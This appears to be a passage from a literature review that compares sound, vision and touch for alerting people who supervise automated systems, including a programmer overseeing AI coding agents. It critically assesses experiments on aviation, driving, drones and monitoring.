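An alert can get a quick response and still disrupt what the person was doing. Wickens, Prinet and colleagues (2011), in *Auditory-Visual Redundancy in Vehicle Control Interruptions*, analyzed 29 studies in which another task interrupted simulated vehicle control. People did the interrupting task better when it was presented by sound instead of visually, but their driving generally didn't improve. The analysis didn't cover touch.

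This result is somewhat hard to reconcile with multiple resource theory. If sound relieves competition for vision, driving should improve too. The drivers may have prioritised steering all along, leaving it little room to improve, or the sounds may have distracted them and cancelled out the benefit. The result is consistent with both explanations.

Using sound and vision together helped with alerts, locating things in space and the accuracy of verbal communications. But people responded more slowly to verbal communications, possibly because they waited for the end of a spoken message that they could have read faster. Combining sound and vision also hurt performance when the visual part of the interrupting task was away from the main display. A programmer whose agents' messages appear on a second monitor and are also read aloud would have both problems. A brief vibration would avoid the wait,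 but she would still have to turn to the second monitor to find out what it means.

*Supporting Interruption Management and Multimodal Interface Design* (Lu, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) reports three meta-analyses that compare task performance by the modality of the interrupting task. The distinction between interrupting and ongoing tasks applies well to AI agents. If an agent requests permission while a programmer is reviewing code, the request is the interrupting task and the review is the ongoing one. A designer needs to know how the alert affects performance on both.

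### When the gain is largest

Touch seems to help most when people are busy, especially with visual tasks. In the companion analysis to Burke and colleagues' work, adding touch to vision produced a gain of 0.84 under high workload and 0.77 when people did several tasks at once, compared with 0.38 overall. In driving studies, haptic takeover requests also outperformed visual ones most clearly when drivers had a visually demanding side task.

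Multiple resource theory predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that busy people are often looking away from the visual alert. To test between them, researchers would have to put the visual alert where people are already looking, for instance inside the text a driver is reading on a phone. If touch still helped more as the reading became harder, that would be much better evidence for the theory.

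The figures for high workload also come from comparing different experiments. The experiments with a high workload may have used stronger vibrations or weaker visual cues, which would exaggerate the effect of workload. The figures 0.84 and 0.77 are probably not independent evidence, because giving people several tasks is a common way to raise their workload.

In these meta-analyses, workload is an experimental condition, not an outcome. They pool speed, errors and other performance measures, so they don't show whether vibration makes the work feel easier. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the students traced most accurately with vibration alone, yet seven of the 12 disliked it, and eight preferred sound with a colour change. NASA-TLX scores might have shown that the extra accuracy came with more effort or frustration, but the researchers asked only about preferences.

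### What the averages hide

Many of the experiments use short, repetitive tasks. The students with the stylus each completed 432 trials in about half an hour, and a typical trial took 1.6 seconds. People in these experiments know what is coming and are well practiced at responding to it, whereas a supervisor may go a whole afternoon without an alert.

Few of the participants supervise systems for a living. The infantry soldiers were professionals in their own setting, and most people in driving studies drive, but a student who spends half an hour with an unfamiliar interface has no routine for checking it. Experienced operators may check the system habitually and already notice some of the events a vibration would signal, which would make the vibration less useful. They may also have learned to ignore alerts.

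She would have good reason to if most of the alerts were false. In a typical experiment, the software that creates the event also triggers the cue, so the cue is almost always correct and a faster response is nearly always better. In the invented example from section one, 50 of the programmer's 58 alerts were false. If a vibration made her respond to all 58 more quickly, that would count as a success in a study of response time, although most of the faster responses would only interrupt her work sooner.

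Average response times also exclude missed warnings unless researchers assign them a penalty, so neither Zhu and colleagues' analysis nor the one on takeover requests can show how many warnings people would miss, which is what a supervisor most needs to know.

Pooling can also mix redundant cues with informative ones. In one experiment from the companion analysis, 61 people monitored aircraft and read gauges for half an hour. Vibrations told one group when and where an interrupting task had arrived, while the other group had to remember to check the screen. The group with vibrations responded to more of the interrupting tasks, and faster, but it also had information that the other group lacked.

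### How many of the studies involve supervision

Very few of the pooled experiments resemble supervisory monitoring. The companion analysis draws on about 17 experiments, of which two clearly fit. One is the experiment with aircraft and gauges, and the other tested vibration as a master caution signal, the general cockpit warning that something needs attention. Of the 60 articles in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, about six concern automated driving. In most of the others, people were following a car, braking or steering for themselves, and someone who is steering is already paying attention to the road.

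All 19 studies in *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* involve automation, but not necessarily monitoring. Lan's thesis concerns Level 3 cars, which under certain conditions let drivers stop watching the road until a takeover request arrives. Such a driver is more like a programmer who has left her agents running while she answers email than one who is watching four logs. A vibration would probably get a faster response from the programmer answering email than a badge on a screen she isn't looking at. The meta-analyses offer hardly any evidence about a programmer who is still watching the logs and getting bored.

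## Experiments on alerts during monitoring tasks

*Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks* (Cun, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested alarms on people watching a simulated take-off. When a flashing alarm appeared just after they had finished a routine step, they missed it in 16 of 22 cases. Nobody missed it when a vibration at the wrist accompanied the flash. This is good evidence that touch can prevent misses during monitoring, but sound prevented them just as well. At the other moments the researchers tested, the flash alone did about as well as any other alarm.

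Each of the 22 participants worked through nine routine operations, such as calling out a check when the airspeed reached 80 knots. In every run of just under three minutes, one of four faults set off an eight-second alarm, and the participant had to press the key for that fault before the time ran out. The alarm was a flash, a sound, or a combination of flash, sound and vibration. Cun and colleagues did not test vibration on its own because it conveys too little detail. They timed the alarms to coincide with four levels of workload, and each participant received each type of alarm once at each level.

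| Alarm | Misses at low workload (of 22) | Misses at the other three levels (of 66) | Wrong keys at all levels (of 88) | Correct responses at all levels (of 88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 16 | 2 | 3 | 67 |
| Sound | 0 | 2 | 3 | 83 |
| Flash and sound | 0 | 2 | 1 | 85 |
| Flash and vibration | 0 | 2 | 2 | 84 |
| Sound and vibration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 3 | 85 |

### Three senses or two

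Cun and colleagues conclude that the alarm using all three senses was the most effective overall, but their counts don't show that it was best at preventing errors. Sound with vibration produced two more correct responses than all three together, and every alarm that included sound or vibration eliminated misses at low workload. At the other three workload levels, the alarms did not differ significantly in correct responses, wrong keys or misses. A designer might still choose the three-sense alarm because it got the fastest responses at low workload and participants rated it best on a user-experience questionnaire.

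The vibration did not indicate which of the four keys to press, so it must have worked by sending participants back to the screen. This may be why the flash with vibration was not significantly faster than the flash alone, whereas every alarm that included sound was faster at low workload. In the meta-analyses, adding touch mostly saved time and did little for errors. Here it eliminated 16 misses but did not clearly save time. The comparison of times is weak, however, because the average for the flash at low workload comes from only five people who responded correctly. The paper also prints the same test statistic for response times at low workload and at one of the high levels, which may be a copying mistake.

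### Why people missed the flash

"Low workload" is a slightly misleading name for the moment when people missed the flash. It scored 6 on the scale that Cun and colleagues used, while the quietest moment scored 0 and the two busiest scored 7.6 and 9.6. Only two people missed the flash at the quietest moment and nobody missed it at the two busiest, so misses didn't simply increase as the work got lighter.

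Cun and colleagues suggest that people relaxed after completing a step. They may instead have been looking at a different part of the screen. The operations just before and after this alarm depended on altitude, whereas those at the other three levels depended on airspeed. The researchers report no eye-movement data, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Neither relies much on multiple resource theory, which predicts that touch helps most when the eyes are busiest.

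Both could easily happen to the programmer with four agents. She might approve one agent's request and sit back for a moment, or keep watching that agent's log while a badge appears beside another agent. A buzz or a chime would help in either case.

The type of alarm made almost no difference to workload. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX after every run, and the only significant effect was on the performance scale at low workload. There, the three-sense alarm differed from both the flash and sound alone, even though nobody had missed the sound. This is weak evidence that alarms leave workload unchanged, because participants rated the whole run and an eight-second alarm takes up less than 5% of it.

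People can also notice an alarm without giving it priority. At one of the busy moments, the alarm coincided with a spoken callout that participants had learned to answer at once, but they had been told to deal with the alarm first. With sound alone, 20 of the 22 did so, compared with 14 for the flash. Cun and colleagues conclude that sound is better at getting people to prioritize an alarm. However, the differences across all six alarms were not significant, and sound and flash are only one of 15 possible pairs. Sound with vibration, which had the most correct responses in the experiment, did worst on this measure, with 13.

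### Interrupting someone whose eyes are busy

Supervisors who notice an alert still have to fit the new task around their current one. *Multimodal Information Presentation in Support of Timesharing and Effective Interruption Management* (Ho, Nikolic and Sarter, 2001) describes an experiment on this problem in which 32 students directed simulated air traffic for an hour. A flashing red box occasionally announced a second task, counting fast pulses among slow ones. The pulses were circles flashing at the bottom of the screen, beeps in a headset or vibrations at the wrists. Because the announcement was always visual, the experiment tested the modality of the interrupting task and did not test combined alerts.

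The students did about 37% of the sound and touch tasks while continuing to direct traffic, but only 16% of the visual ones. When they counted while directing traffic, they miscounted the visual pulses significantly more often than the beeps or vibrations. When they only counted, they were equally accurate with all three. They also seem to have anticipated the difficulty. When a task could wait for up to two minutes, they put off the visual ones for 22.4 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 for touch and 14.7 for sound. Of the 32 students, 31 considered the visual task the hardest.

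Multiple resource theory would predict this if it included touch, but Ho and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about the cause. The students may have had separate mental resources for vibration, or they may simply not have had to look back and forth between the aircraft and the circles. The students also had some choice about which tasks to combine, so the visual tasks they combined may have differed from the others in urgency or timing.

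Three times during the busiest half hour, an aircraft strayed from its assigned route, and the students were supposed to report it. This was the part of the experiment most like supervising agents, but the paper doesn't report how many students noticed or whether the interruptions led to more conflicts between aircraft. Touch clearly made it easier to count pulses while directing traffic, but it's unclear whether it kept the interruptions from disrupting the monitoring.

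Ho and colleagues also varied what the students knew about a waiting task. One group automatically learned its modality, its urgency and the time remaining. The other group learned only that a task was waiting, and had to click for the details. The second group did worse on urgent tasks, which started before they could get the details, than on tasks that could wait. The first group did equally well on both. Students who had to click evidently wanted the details, since they made 61% of their requests within two seconds of noticing the red box.

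### Vibrations that describe the problem

An alert could carry some of that information. In *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues to Support Task and Interruption*, Hameed, Ferris and colleagues (2009) asked 30 engineering students to play the supervisor of a water system on a space shuttle. Their main task was to judge whether sums on a screen were correct. In half of the ten-second trials, a signal indicated a problem with the water system, and the student had to decide whether to leave the sum to deal with the problem.

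In one version of the signal, the students wore a glove that vibrated against one of three fingers. The finger showed which part of the water system had the problem, the speed of the pulses showed how important the problem was, and the length of the vibration showed how long the repair would take. In another version, three circles just above the sums flashed in the same code. The third version, copied from an existing system, was an exclamation mark over a small clock icon and gave no details.

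The students detected 99.2% of the vibrations and 99.2% of the flashing circles, but only 83.3% of the exclamation marks, so a more noticeable visual signal reduced misses as much as vibration did. The circles might not work as well in an ordinary office. Hameed and colleagues acknowledge that the students kept their heads fairly still and their eyes on the centre of the screen, which made the circles easy to notice. The students' hands were also resting on a table, which made the vibrations easy to feel. The experiment never combined circles with vibrations, so it can't show whether using both would have helped.

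The code had 18 patterns, more than the 12 the programmer would need for four agents and three levels of urgency. Across the circles and vibrations, students interpreted all three pieces of information correctly in 70.7% of cases. With vibration, they correctly identified the part of the system 93.7% of the time, the importance 90.1% and the length of the repair 83.1%. A supervisor could probably learn to distinguish urgent alerts from routine ones, but if she misread nearly three alerts in ten, she would soon stop relying on the code and look at the screen.

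As instructed, the students switched to 93.1% of the problems they correctly recognised as highly important and to only 1.3% of those they recognised as unimportant. They ignored the length of the repair, perhaps because it was the hardest part of the alert to decode. A vibration that distinguishes urgent from routine requests could spare the programmer some needless interruptions if the software judges urgency well, which is harder to do for a coding agent's requests than for problems with a water tank.

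The signals slightly reduced accuracy. Students judged 97.4% of sums correctly in trials without a flashing circle and 93.8% in trials with one. With vibration, accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 95.8%. Touch signals may therefore disturb a visual task less, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the circle and vibration conditions.

Much of this work grew out of research on cockpits, where pilots can overlook a change in what the automation is doing. Hameed and colleagues cite flight-deck studies by Nadine Sarter's group, including one by Sklar and Sarter from 1999, to support the view that vibration catches attention wherever a person is looking and is less disruptive than sound. They also describe a flight simulation by Kara Latorella in which instructions from air traffic control interrupted pilots during a listening task. The pilots made far fewer errors when the instruction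 appeared as text on a screen than when it was spoken, because they were already listening to something else.

### Cues that pick out the target

The largest reduction in errors comes from an experiment with 60 cadets at the United States Military Academy. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi-sensory cues*, Hancock, Mercado and colleagues (2013) had the cadets monitor three screens at once. The first showed a chat room, where they had to acknowledge messages from a particular sender. The second showed the view from a moving vehicle, where they looked for a certain route marker, and the third showed a map on which new symbols appeared. Each five-minute session had 15 targets. The cadets did one session without cues, one with a belt that vibrated on the side of the relevant screen, one with a tone from a speaker under that screen, and one with both.

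| Cue | Response time (seconds) | Mean misses | Mean false responses | NASA-TLX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 35.6 |
| Vibration | 1.94 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 24.6 |
| Tone | 2.12 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 23.1 |
| Both | 1.93 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 21.3 |

Compared with no cue, the tone and vibration together reduced misses by 86%, made responses 43% faster and lowered workload scores by 40%. But the reduction in misses seems to come mostly from the tone. Vibration alone did not significantly reduce misses, and adding it to the tone did not significantly reduce them further. The vibration shortened response times by almost a second and a half, but the tone shortened them by nearly as much.

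The cues also gave the cadets a lot of help that had little to do with touch or hearing. They came only for real targets, at the moment each one appeared, and indicated the right screen. In the chat room, they marked the messages that mattered, which probably explains why false responses fell as well. Hancock and colleagues didn't test a visual cue, such as a coloured border around the relevant screen, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement depended on using another sense.

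The cues gave people more signals to deal with, yet their workload scores for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration all fell. Searching three screens is hard work, and the cues removed much of the search. Cun and colleagues' experiment required little searching, and workload hardly changed. Hancock and colleagues found no significant change in the cadets' ratings of their own performance, although misses had fallen sharply. This fits the point in section one that people can't take account of errors they don't know they have made.

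An on-screen warning can have some of the same effects. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) analysed results from 21 people who supervised three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its route. If the person supervising didn't correct it within six seconds, it either returned by itself or stopped. In some sessions, an orange icon beside the map marked each drifting robot.

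With six robots, the icon reduced the median number of stopped robots from two to zero and helped people respond about two seconds sooner. With three, it helped them respond about a second sooner but made no significant difference to the number that stopped. Presumably people could watch three robots closely enough to catch the problems without help. The icon also made important information less tiring to find. It used no sound or vibration, so these results give some idea of how much benefit an experiment could wrongly attribute to touch if it compared a haptic alert with no alert at all.

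Bahodi and colleagues also found that people rated the robots' automation as more capable when there were six robots, although each robot was programmed the same way. When people supervised six robots without the icon, more of the drifting robots corrected themselves before anyone intervened. People may have become overconfident in the robots after seeing them recover from problems that no one had caught in time.

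### Faster responses to messages and warnings

Army platoon leaders also responded sooner to alerts they could hear or feel, but the researchers didn't measure errors. In *Effects of Alerts on Army Infantry Platoon Leader Decision Making and Performance* (2006), Krausman, Pettitt and Elliott placed infantry officers in a simulated command vehicle with a map, drone video and radio messages. An alert announced each new text message and continued until the officer opened it, so an ignored alert was recorded as a long delay, not a miss.

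In the first experiment, eight of 12 officers took more than ten seconds to respond to a red box on the screen. Only one took that long with a vibration on the upper arm, and none did with a beep. In the second experiment, with 11 officers, every alert included the red box. Adding either a beep or a vibration made responses significantly faster, by up to 63% according to Krausman and colleagues. The two combinations were about equally fast. Officers found the beep more annoying and thought vibration interfered less with the radio traffic they were listening to, but they warned that they might not feel the vibration in a moving vehicle.

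This is one of the few direct tests of adding a haptic alert to an unchanged visual one, and the officers' situation was fairly similar to that of someone receiving a permission request from an AI agent. They had other work on their screens, the alert meant only that a message was waiting, and they had to open the message to find out what it was about. They also complained that with only the red box they had to keep checking the screen to avoid missing messages, and the programmer might have the same complaint. The experiment can't show whether officers who opened messages sooner made better decisions.

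Studies of drone operators suggest that touch adds less when sound is already present. *Baseline and Multimodal UAV GCS Interface Design* (Giang, Masnavi and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Canadian military, summarises two experiments by Gloria Calhoun and colleagues. In the first, people flew a simulated drone and received visual alerts accompanied by sounds, wrist vibrations, or both. They responded faster to requests for information when vibration replaced the sound, but adding vibration to the sound made no significant difference for warnings. This difference may also be due to the vibrations themselves, which were on both wrists for requests and only one for warnings. In the second experiment, a sound or a vibration improved on the visual alert, and sound was as effective as vibration even when people had a lot to listen to.

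*Multimodal Displays for Enhancing Performance in a Supervisory Monitoring Task* (2013) tested sound and vibration displays with participants who flew a short drone mission and watched for critical events while doing a secondary task. A sound conveyed the engine's speed, and vibrations conveyed disturbances in the aircraft's orientation. The sound helped people detect engine problems sooner, but the vibrations provided no benefit. Since the two displays covered different events, this doesn't show that sound is better than touch. The aircraft's orientation may have been easy to see on the screen.

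### Quicker reactions, more work

The results so far come mostly from students, cadets and young officers, but Aricò, Reynal and colleagues (2019), in *How Neurophysiological Measures Can be Used to Enhance the Evaluation of Remote*, tested 16 professional air traffic controllers. They worked in a simulated remote tower, where controllers watch an airport on a wall of screens instead of through a window. If an aircraft moved on the ground without permission, a sound came from its direction until the controller turned towards it. If an aircraft entered the runway while another was about to land, the controller's chair also vibrated. Each controller did one ten-minute session with these alerts and another without them.

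The alerts cut average reaction times by about half for runway incursions and by more than 80% for unauthorised movements. These figures probably overstate the benefit. Without alerts, timing stopped when the controller had dealt with the problem, for instance by telling the landing aircraft to go around, but with alerts it apparently stopped as soon as the controller's head was facing the right way. Part of the reduction may therefore come from leaving out the time needed to deal with the problem. An experienced controller who watched the sessions saw no significant improvement in overall performance.

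Evidence on workload was mixed. NASA-TLX scores hardly changed, at 39 without the alerts and 42 with them. An index based on electrical activity in the brain (EEG) was significantly higher in sessions with alerts. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was also higher, but the difference was barely significant. The expert's ratings are hard to use because the paper reports that they rose with the alerts but gives figures that show a fall.

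The timing suggests that vibration did not increase the controllers' workload. The EEG workload index rose around unauthorised movements, when the alert was only a sound. During runway incursions, when the chair also vibrated, the index was the same with and without the alerts. Aricò and colleagues suggest that the sound made controllers aware of events they would otherwise have overlooked, and that this awareness took effort. If so, the higher workload is partly a sign that the alert was working. Similarly, a programmer's workload will rise when she learns that an agent is deleting files, because she then has a problem to deal with.

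In *When is less more?*, Seagull, Wickens and Loeb (2001) asked people to monitor six vital signs of a simulated patient while doing a manual tracking task. The vital signs were presented on a screen, as sounds, or both ways at once. People detected changes no faster with both than with the screen alone. Tracking suffered least with sound alone and most with both. Seagull and colleagues call this a negative redundancy gain.

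This experiment used sound rather than touch, and the sounds displayed the patient's condition rather than giving occasional alerts. The result is still a warning for anyone who wants to present the state of four agents through both vibration and a screen. With sound alone, people could keep their eyes on the tracking task. When the same information was also on the screen, they may have kept checking it there, and so had two displays to attend to.

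### When a second sense helped

Many of the large gains in these experiments came from giving people an alert when they had none, or a conspicuous alert in place of a faint one. Fewer comparisons show what happens when people already have a signal and researchers add another sense to it. The most relevant ones are:

| Existing signal | Addition | Errors | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash just after a routine step (Cun and colleagues) | Vibration | Misses fell from 16 to 0 | No significant change |
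| Flash at three other moments (Cun and colleagues) | Vibration | No significant change | No significant change |
| Tone under the relevant screen (Hancock and colleagues) | Vibration | No significant change | No significant change |
| Red box on a busy screen (Krausman and colleagues) | Vibration | Not measured | Faster |
| Visual warning with sound (Calhoun, in Giang and colleagues) | Vibration | Not given | No significant change |
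| Vital signs on a screen (Seagull and colleagues) | Sound | Not given, but tracking got worse | No significant change |

Adding a second modality reduced errors when people were missing the first alert altogether. It saved time but did not reduce errors when they would have noticed the visual alert eventually. This was the case for the platoon leaders, whose alert stayed on until they responded. A second modality had neither effect when people were already noticing the alert, because they were looking at it or because it came with a sound. The difficulty of the work seems to have mattered less than whether people noticed the existing alert.

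The evidence that touch prevents misses is therefore narrower than it appears from the headline figures. The only clear result in the table comes from 22 people at one point in one procedure, and a sound would have had the same effect. No experiment in the table shows that touch prevents misses better than sound does.

People in these experiments were also much busier with alerts than most supervisors are. Hameed and colleagues' students received one about every 20 seconds, and the cadets had a target about as often. Cun and colleagues' participants waited longer but could expect an alarm in every run. A supervisor who isn't expecting an alert would probably overlook a badge more often than these participants did, so a vibration would be more useful to her, unless false alerts had led her to ignore it.

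If the programmer with four agents sees permission requests only as silent badges, a buzz would probably help her respond sooner and miss fewer of them. If her computer already chimes, the buzz is likely to add little unless she mutes the sound or walks away from her desk.

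## Experiments on haptic displays of position and motion

A vibration can signal that something needs attention, but it can also show where a hazard is, how far a drone has drifted or which way the automation is steering. In small laboratory experiments, people with these displays felt more aware of the hazards around a vehicle, and they corrected drifting drones about two and a half seconds sooner than with a brief alert. But none of these experiments shows that the displays reduce misses, and much of what they conveyed has no obvious counterpart in an AI agent that edits files.

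### Hazard positions on the back and chest

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University monitor a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone. In each trial, the vehicle travelled on its own for about ten seconds. A sound then signalled the hazard, and up to three other vehicles or drones approached at 15 metres a second from about 50 metres away. Participants pressed a key when they were ready, then reported how many had approached, from where and in what order. They filled in the SART and the NASA-TLX after every trial.

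In one condition, participants watched camera views on three large monitors. In another, the monitors were off and participants wore a vest with 40 small vibrating motors, half on the front and half on the back. In the third, they used both the monitors and the vest. Each participant did three trials per condition with each type of vehicle, 18 in all.

Hazards could approach the ground vehicle from eight positions, and a one-second vibration at a matching place on the wearer's back marked each approaching vehicle. The drone had 14 possible hazard positions at three altitudes, so the researchers split the information between the front and back of the vest. A vibration on the back gave the horizontal direction, while one on the upper chest or the abdomen meant that the hazard was above or below. In pilot tests, vibrations that swept across the body had worked for single hazards but confused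 people when several came at once.

| Vehicle and display | Overall awareness (SART) | Understanding | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, monitors only | 21.28 | 4.99 | 4.74 |
| Ground, vest only | 23.69 | 5.27 | 4.64 |
| Ground, both | 25.45 | 5.88 | 4.81 |
| Drone, monitors only | 15.98 | 4.30 | 5.44 |
| Drone, vest only | 21.52 | 4.95 | 5.53 |
| Drone, both | 21.52 | 5.09 | 5.79 |

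Across the two vehicles, participants rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest alone (g = 0.77) and with both displays (g = 0.80) than with the monitors alone. The two vest conditions did not differ significantly. Understanding, one of the three parts of the SART, was significantly higher with both displays than with either alone, but it was not significantly higher with the vest alone than with the monitors alone. The gains look larger for the drone, but the difference was not significant.

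The paper's text gives 23.69 for the ground vehicle with both displays, the same as for the vest alone, whereas its table gives 25.45. The SART formula, understanding plus supply minus demand, shows which is right. This version of the questionnaire has three items on understanding, four on supply and three on demand, so the averages in the table give:

3 × 5.88 + 4 × 4.72 − 3 × 3.70 = 17.64 + 18.88 − 11.10 = 25.42

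That matches 25.45 within rounding, so 23.69 is an error. The paper's formula includes only three supply items, which would give 20.70, so that must be a mistake too.

### Where the higher awareness scores came from

The same arithmetic shows how much each part of the SART contributed to the improvement over the monitors alone:

| Vehicle and display | From understanding | From supply | From lower demand | Total gain |
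|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, vest only | 0.84 | 0.24 | 1.32 | 2.40 |
| Ground, both | 2.67 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 4.15 |
| Drone, vest only | 1.95 | 0.32 | 3.27 | 5.54 |
| Drone, both | 2.37 | 1.64 | 1.50 | 5.51 |

With the vest alone, more than half of the gain came from participants rating the situation as less demanding, which on this questionnaire means less unstable, complex and variable. The situation may have seemed simpler because they had little information about it, since their monitors were blank and they felt at most a few short vibrations. With both displays, about half of the gain came from higher ratings of understanding, which is better evidence that participants knew more. These shares are approximate because the differences in demand were not significant.

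Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest alone is "sufficient for hazard awareness in supervisory monitoring." The ratings can't support this, because participants couldn't lower their ratings for hazards they had missed or misread. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which SART ratings were more closely related to operators' confidence than to what they knew.

The researchers had the data for a better test, because participants reported the number, positions and order of the hazards after every trial, and the computer recorded when they pressed the key. But the paper gives no results for accuracy or response time. The same group had already published two papers on haptic feedback alongside visual displays, one at an IEEE conference in 2025 and the other in *IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems* in 2026. Wang and colleagues cite both as promising for hazard detection,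 but report no accuracy figures from either and note that neither measured workload. Their paper therefore leaves open whether the vest reduces errors.

The experiment also provides only weak evidence that the vest adds no mental workload. Workload did not differ significantly between the three displays, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest improved awareness without adding to workload. But they calculate that this test had a power of only 0.39, which means that if the true differences were as large as the observed ones, an experiment of this size would detect them only 39% of the time. Even 0.39 is probably too high, because the same method gives a power of 0.94 for demand, which narrowly missed significance, and a result that close to the threshold normally implies a power of about one half.

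With the drone, participants rated the situation as much less demanding when they had only the vest than when they had the monitors, but they reported slightly more workload. In every condition, people who rated demand higher also tended to report more workload, so we might expect both scores to fall together. Decoding the vibrations may have taken up the effort that participants saved by not watching the monitors, though a difference in workload this small could easily be chance.

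### Better information or a better sense

The vest conveyed each hazard's position, taken from the simulation's data. The monitors only showed the scene, so participants had to find the hazards themselves. The comparison therefore mixes added information with a change of modality, the problem described in section two. An arrow on the screen pointing to each hazard might have raised awareness just as much.

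Wang and colleagues argue that the vest-only condition shows where the benefit came from. Earlier studies had compared monitors alone with monitors plus haptic feedback, so they couldn't separate the effect of touch from the effect of having two signals. The new condition shows that awareness ratings can rise without a second signal, but not that touch caused the rise.

The monitors were at a particular disadvantage with the drone because its cameras pointed forward, backward, up and down, but not left or right. If these cameras had the same 120-degree view as the ground vehicle's, the front and back views left a 60-degree gap on each side. Another drone approaching from directly left at the same altitude would not have appeared in any of the four views, but would have triggered a vibration on the vest.

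The experiment also didn't test whether a haptic alert helps people notice that something has happened, which is where it could do most to prevent misses. A sound announced the hazards in every condition, the hazards came about ten seconds into every trial, and participants had unlimited time to respond. They were locating a hazard they already knew about, whereas the programmer in section one didn't know there was anything to look for.

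Task & Purpose describes work on multisensory alerts for US Army drone pilots, in which a buzz on the right shoulder means that something on the right needs attention. A proponent quoted there says that people "don't really need to think about these cues as much," because they resemble the way people naturally locate a threat. This is a good argument for using touch to show direction, but it fits Wang and colleagues' ground vehicle better than their drone. For the drone, a vibration on the chest meant "above", not "in front", so participants had to translate it. They had eight to ten minutes to learn the vibrations and finished when they said they were confident, without having to reach a set level of accuracy.

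Direction is also most useful to someone who can act on it immediately. *AeroHaptix* (2024) describes a wearable device that vibrates to show drone pilots the directions of several obstacles at once. The device reduced collisions in a complex environment, and pilots reported less physical workload and better situation awareness. Collisions measure performance directly, unlike the ratings from Cranfield. But the pilots were steering, which supervisors don't do, so they could respond to a vibration on the left by moving right.

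### Feeling the automation's command

In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) used touch to convey the automation's commands to its supervisor. People who steer a vehicle know what command they have just given, so they can anticipate the movement that follows, but a supervisor usually sees only the movement. They proposed a joystick that moves under the supervisor's hand so that she can feel the command.

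In the experiment, an operator used a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets, occasionally switching targets. The participant watched the cursor and all three targets on another screen and pressed a key to show which target the operator was following. Ten people each did this for 90 seconds in three conditions. In one, the participant's own joystick stayed still. In another, a bar linked it to the operator's joystick, so the participant could see it move. In the third, the participant also rested a hand on the linked joystick and let it carry the hand from side to side.

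Control theory explains why the command might help. The position of the joystick set the speed of the cursor. Suppose that the operator pushes the joystick further the further the cursor is from the target:

command = gain × (target position − cursor position)

Anyone who knows the command can then work backwards:

target position = cursor position + command ÷ gain

Say the cursor is at 10, the gain is 4, and the three targets are at 9, 12 and 14. A supervisor who saw only the cursor's position would guess the nearest target, at 9. But if the command is 16 units per second to the right, the operator must be aiming for the target at 14, because 10 + 16 ÷ 4 = 14.

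The command also runs ahead of the cursor's position by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees), because it sets the cursor's speed. If the cursor takes two seconds to swing back and forth, the joystick reaches the end of its swing half a second before the cursor does. Gilbert and colleagues simulated an operator with a typical human reaction delay of 0.14 seconds. Adding the command reduced the simulated operator's error in estimating the target's position by about 30%.

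That simulation probably exaggerates the advantage, because it assumes that a supervisor without the command uses only the cursor's position. In this set-up, the speed of the cursor is the command, and people can see how fast a cursor is moving. The joystick therefore largely repeated something that was already on the screen, which makes this a fairer test of touch than the vest. The results were modest:

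| Access to the command | Time on the correct target | Average delay (seconds) | Operator's tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 | 1.15 |
| Seen | 84.7% | 0.56 | 1.57 |
| Felt | 88.3% | 0.49 | 1.45 |

Feeling the joystick gave significantly better accuracy than seeing it, by about three seconds of a 90-second trial. No other two conditions differed significantly. For a designer, the more useful comparison is between feeling the command and having an ordinary screen. Feeling the command was better by about a second and a half, but this difference was not significant.

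Watching the joystick was a weak alternative to feeling it. Participants had to divide their attention between the joystick and the screen, and they said they either ignored the joystick or found it distracting. They had also practised feeling the command but not seeing it. An arrow attached to the cursor, whose length showed the command, would have been a better visual display and might have worked as well as feeling the command.

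A person played the part of the automation in this experiment. This operator's tracking error varied between conditions and was strongly correlated with participants' performance (0.87). The operator tracked worse when the bar linked the joysticks, partly because the bar added weight. When participants felt the command, they followed a less accurate operator than when they had no access to it, so the experiment may understate how much touch helps compared with an ordinary screen. But the operator was more accurate when participants felt the command than when they saw it, which may account for some of the significant difference between those two conditions. Gilbert and colleagues plan to replace the operator with a motor, which would remove this problem.

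People can feel a command without understanding the reason for it. Ho, Borst and colleagues at Delft University of Technology describe a control stick that pushes back when a remotely flown drone gets near an obstacle. The forces significantly reduced collisions, but operators did not like the system much and did not always understand what the automation intended. Because they were flying the drone themselves, forces they didn't understand interfered with their steering. A supervisor with a passive joystick wouldn't have that problem, but she might still not know why the automation had changed direction.

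### Continuous signals for several drones

In the experiment closest to supervising four AI agents, Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked people to oversee four simulated drones at once (*Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*). Participants had to correct drones that drifted off their planned paths and deal with drones that were going to reach a target late. They also listened to half an hour of radio traffic and clicked a button whenever they heard the word "push".

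A wristband with five motors signalled that a drone was drifting off course, and a vest with eight inflatable air pockets signalled that a drone would arrive late. In one session, both gave continuous signals. The wristband used more motors and shorter gaps between pulses as a drone moved further off course, from one motor about every six seconds at three degrees to three motors every two and a half seconds at nine degrees. The vest inflated four, six or eight air pockets, depending on the target's priority, and kept them inflated until the person dealt with the problem. In the other session, all five motors buzzed once for 0.6 seconds when a drone reached ten degrees off course, and all eight air pockets inflated for two seconds when a drone was going to be late.

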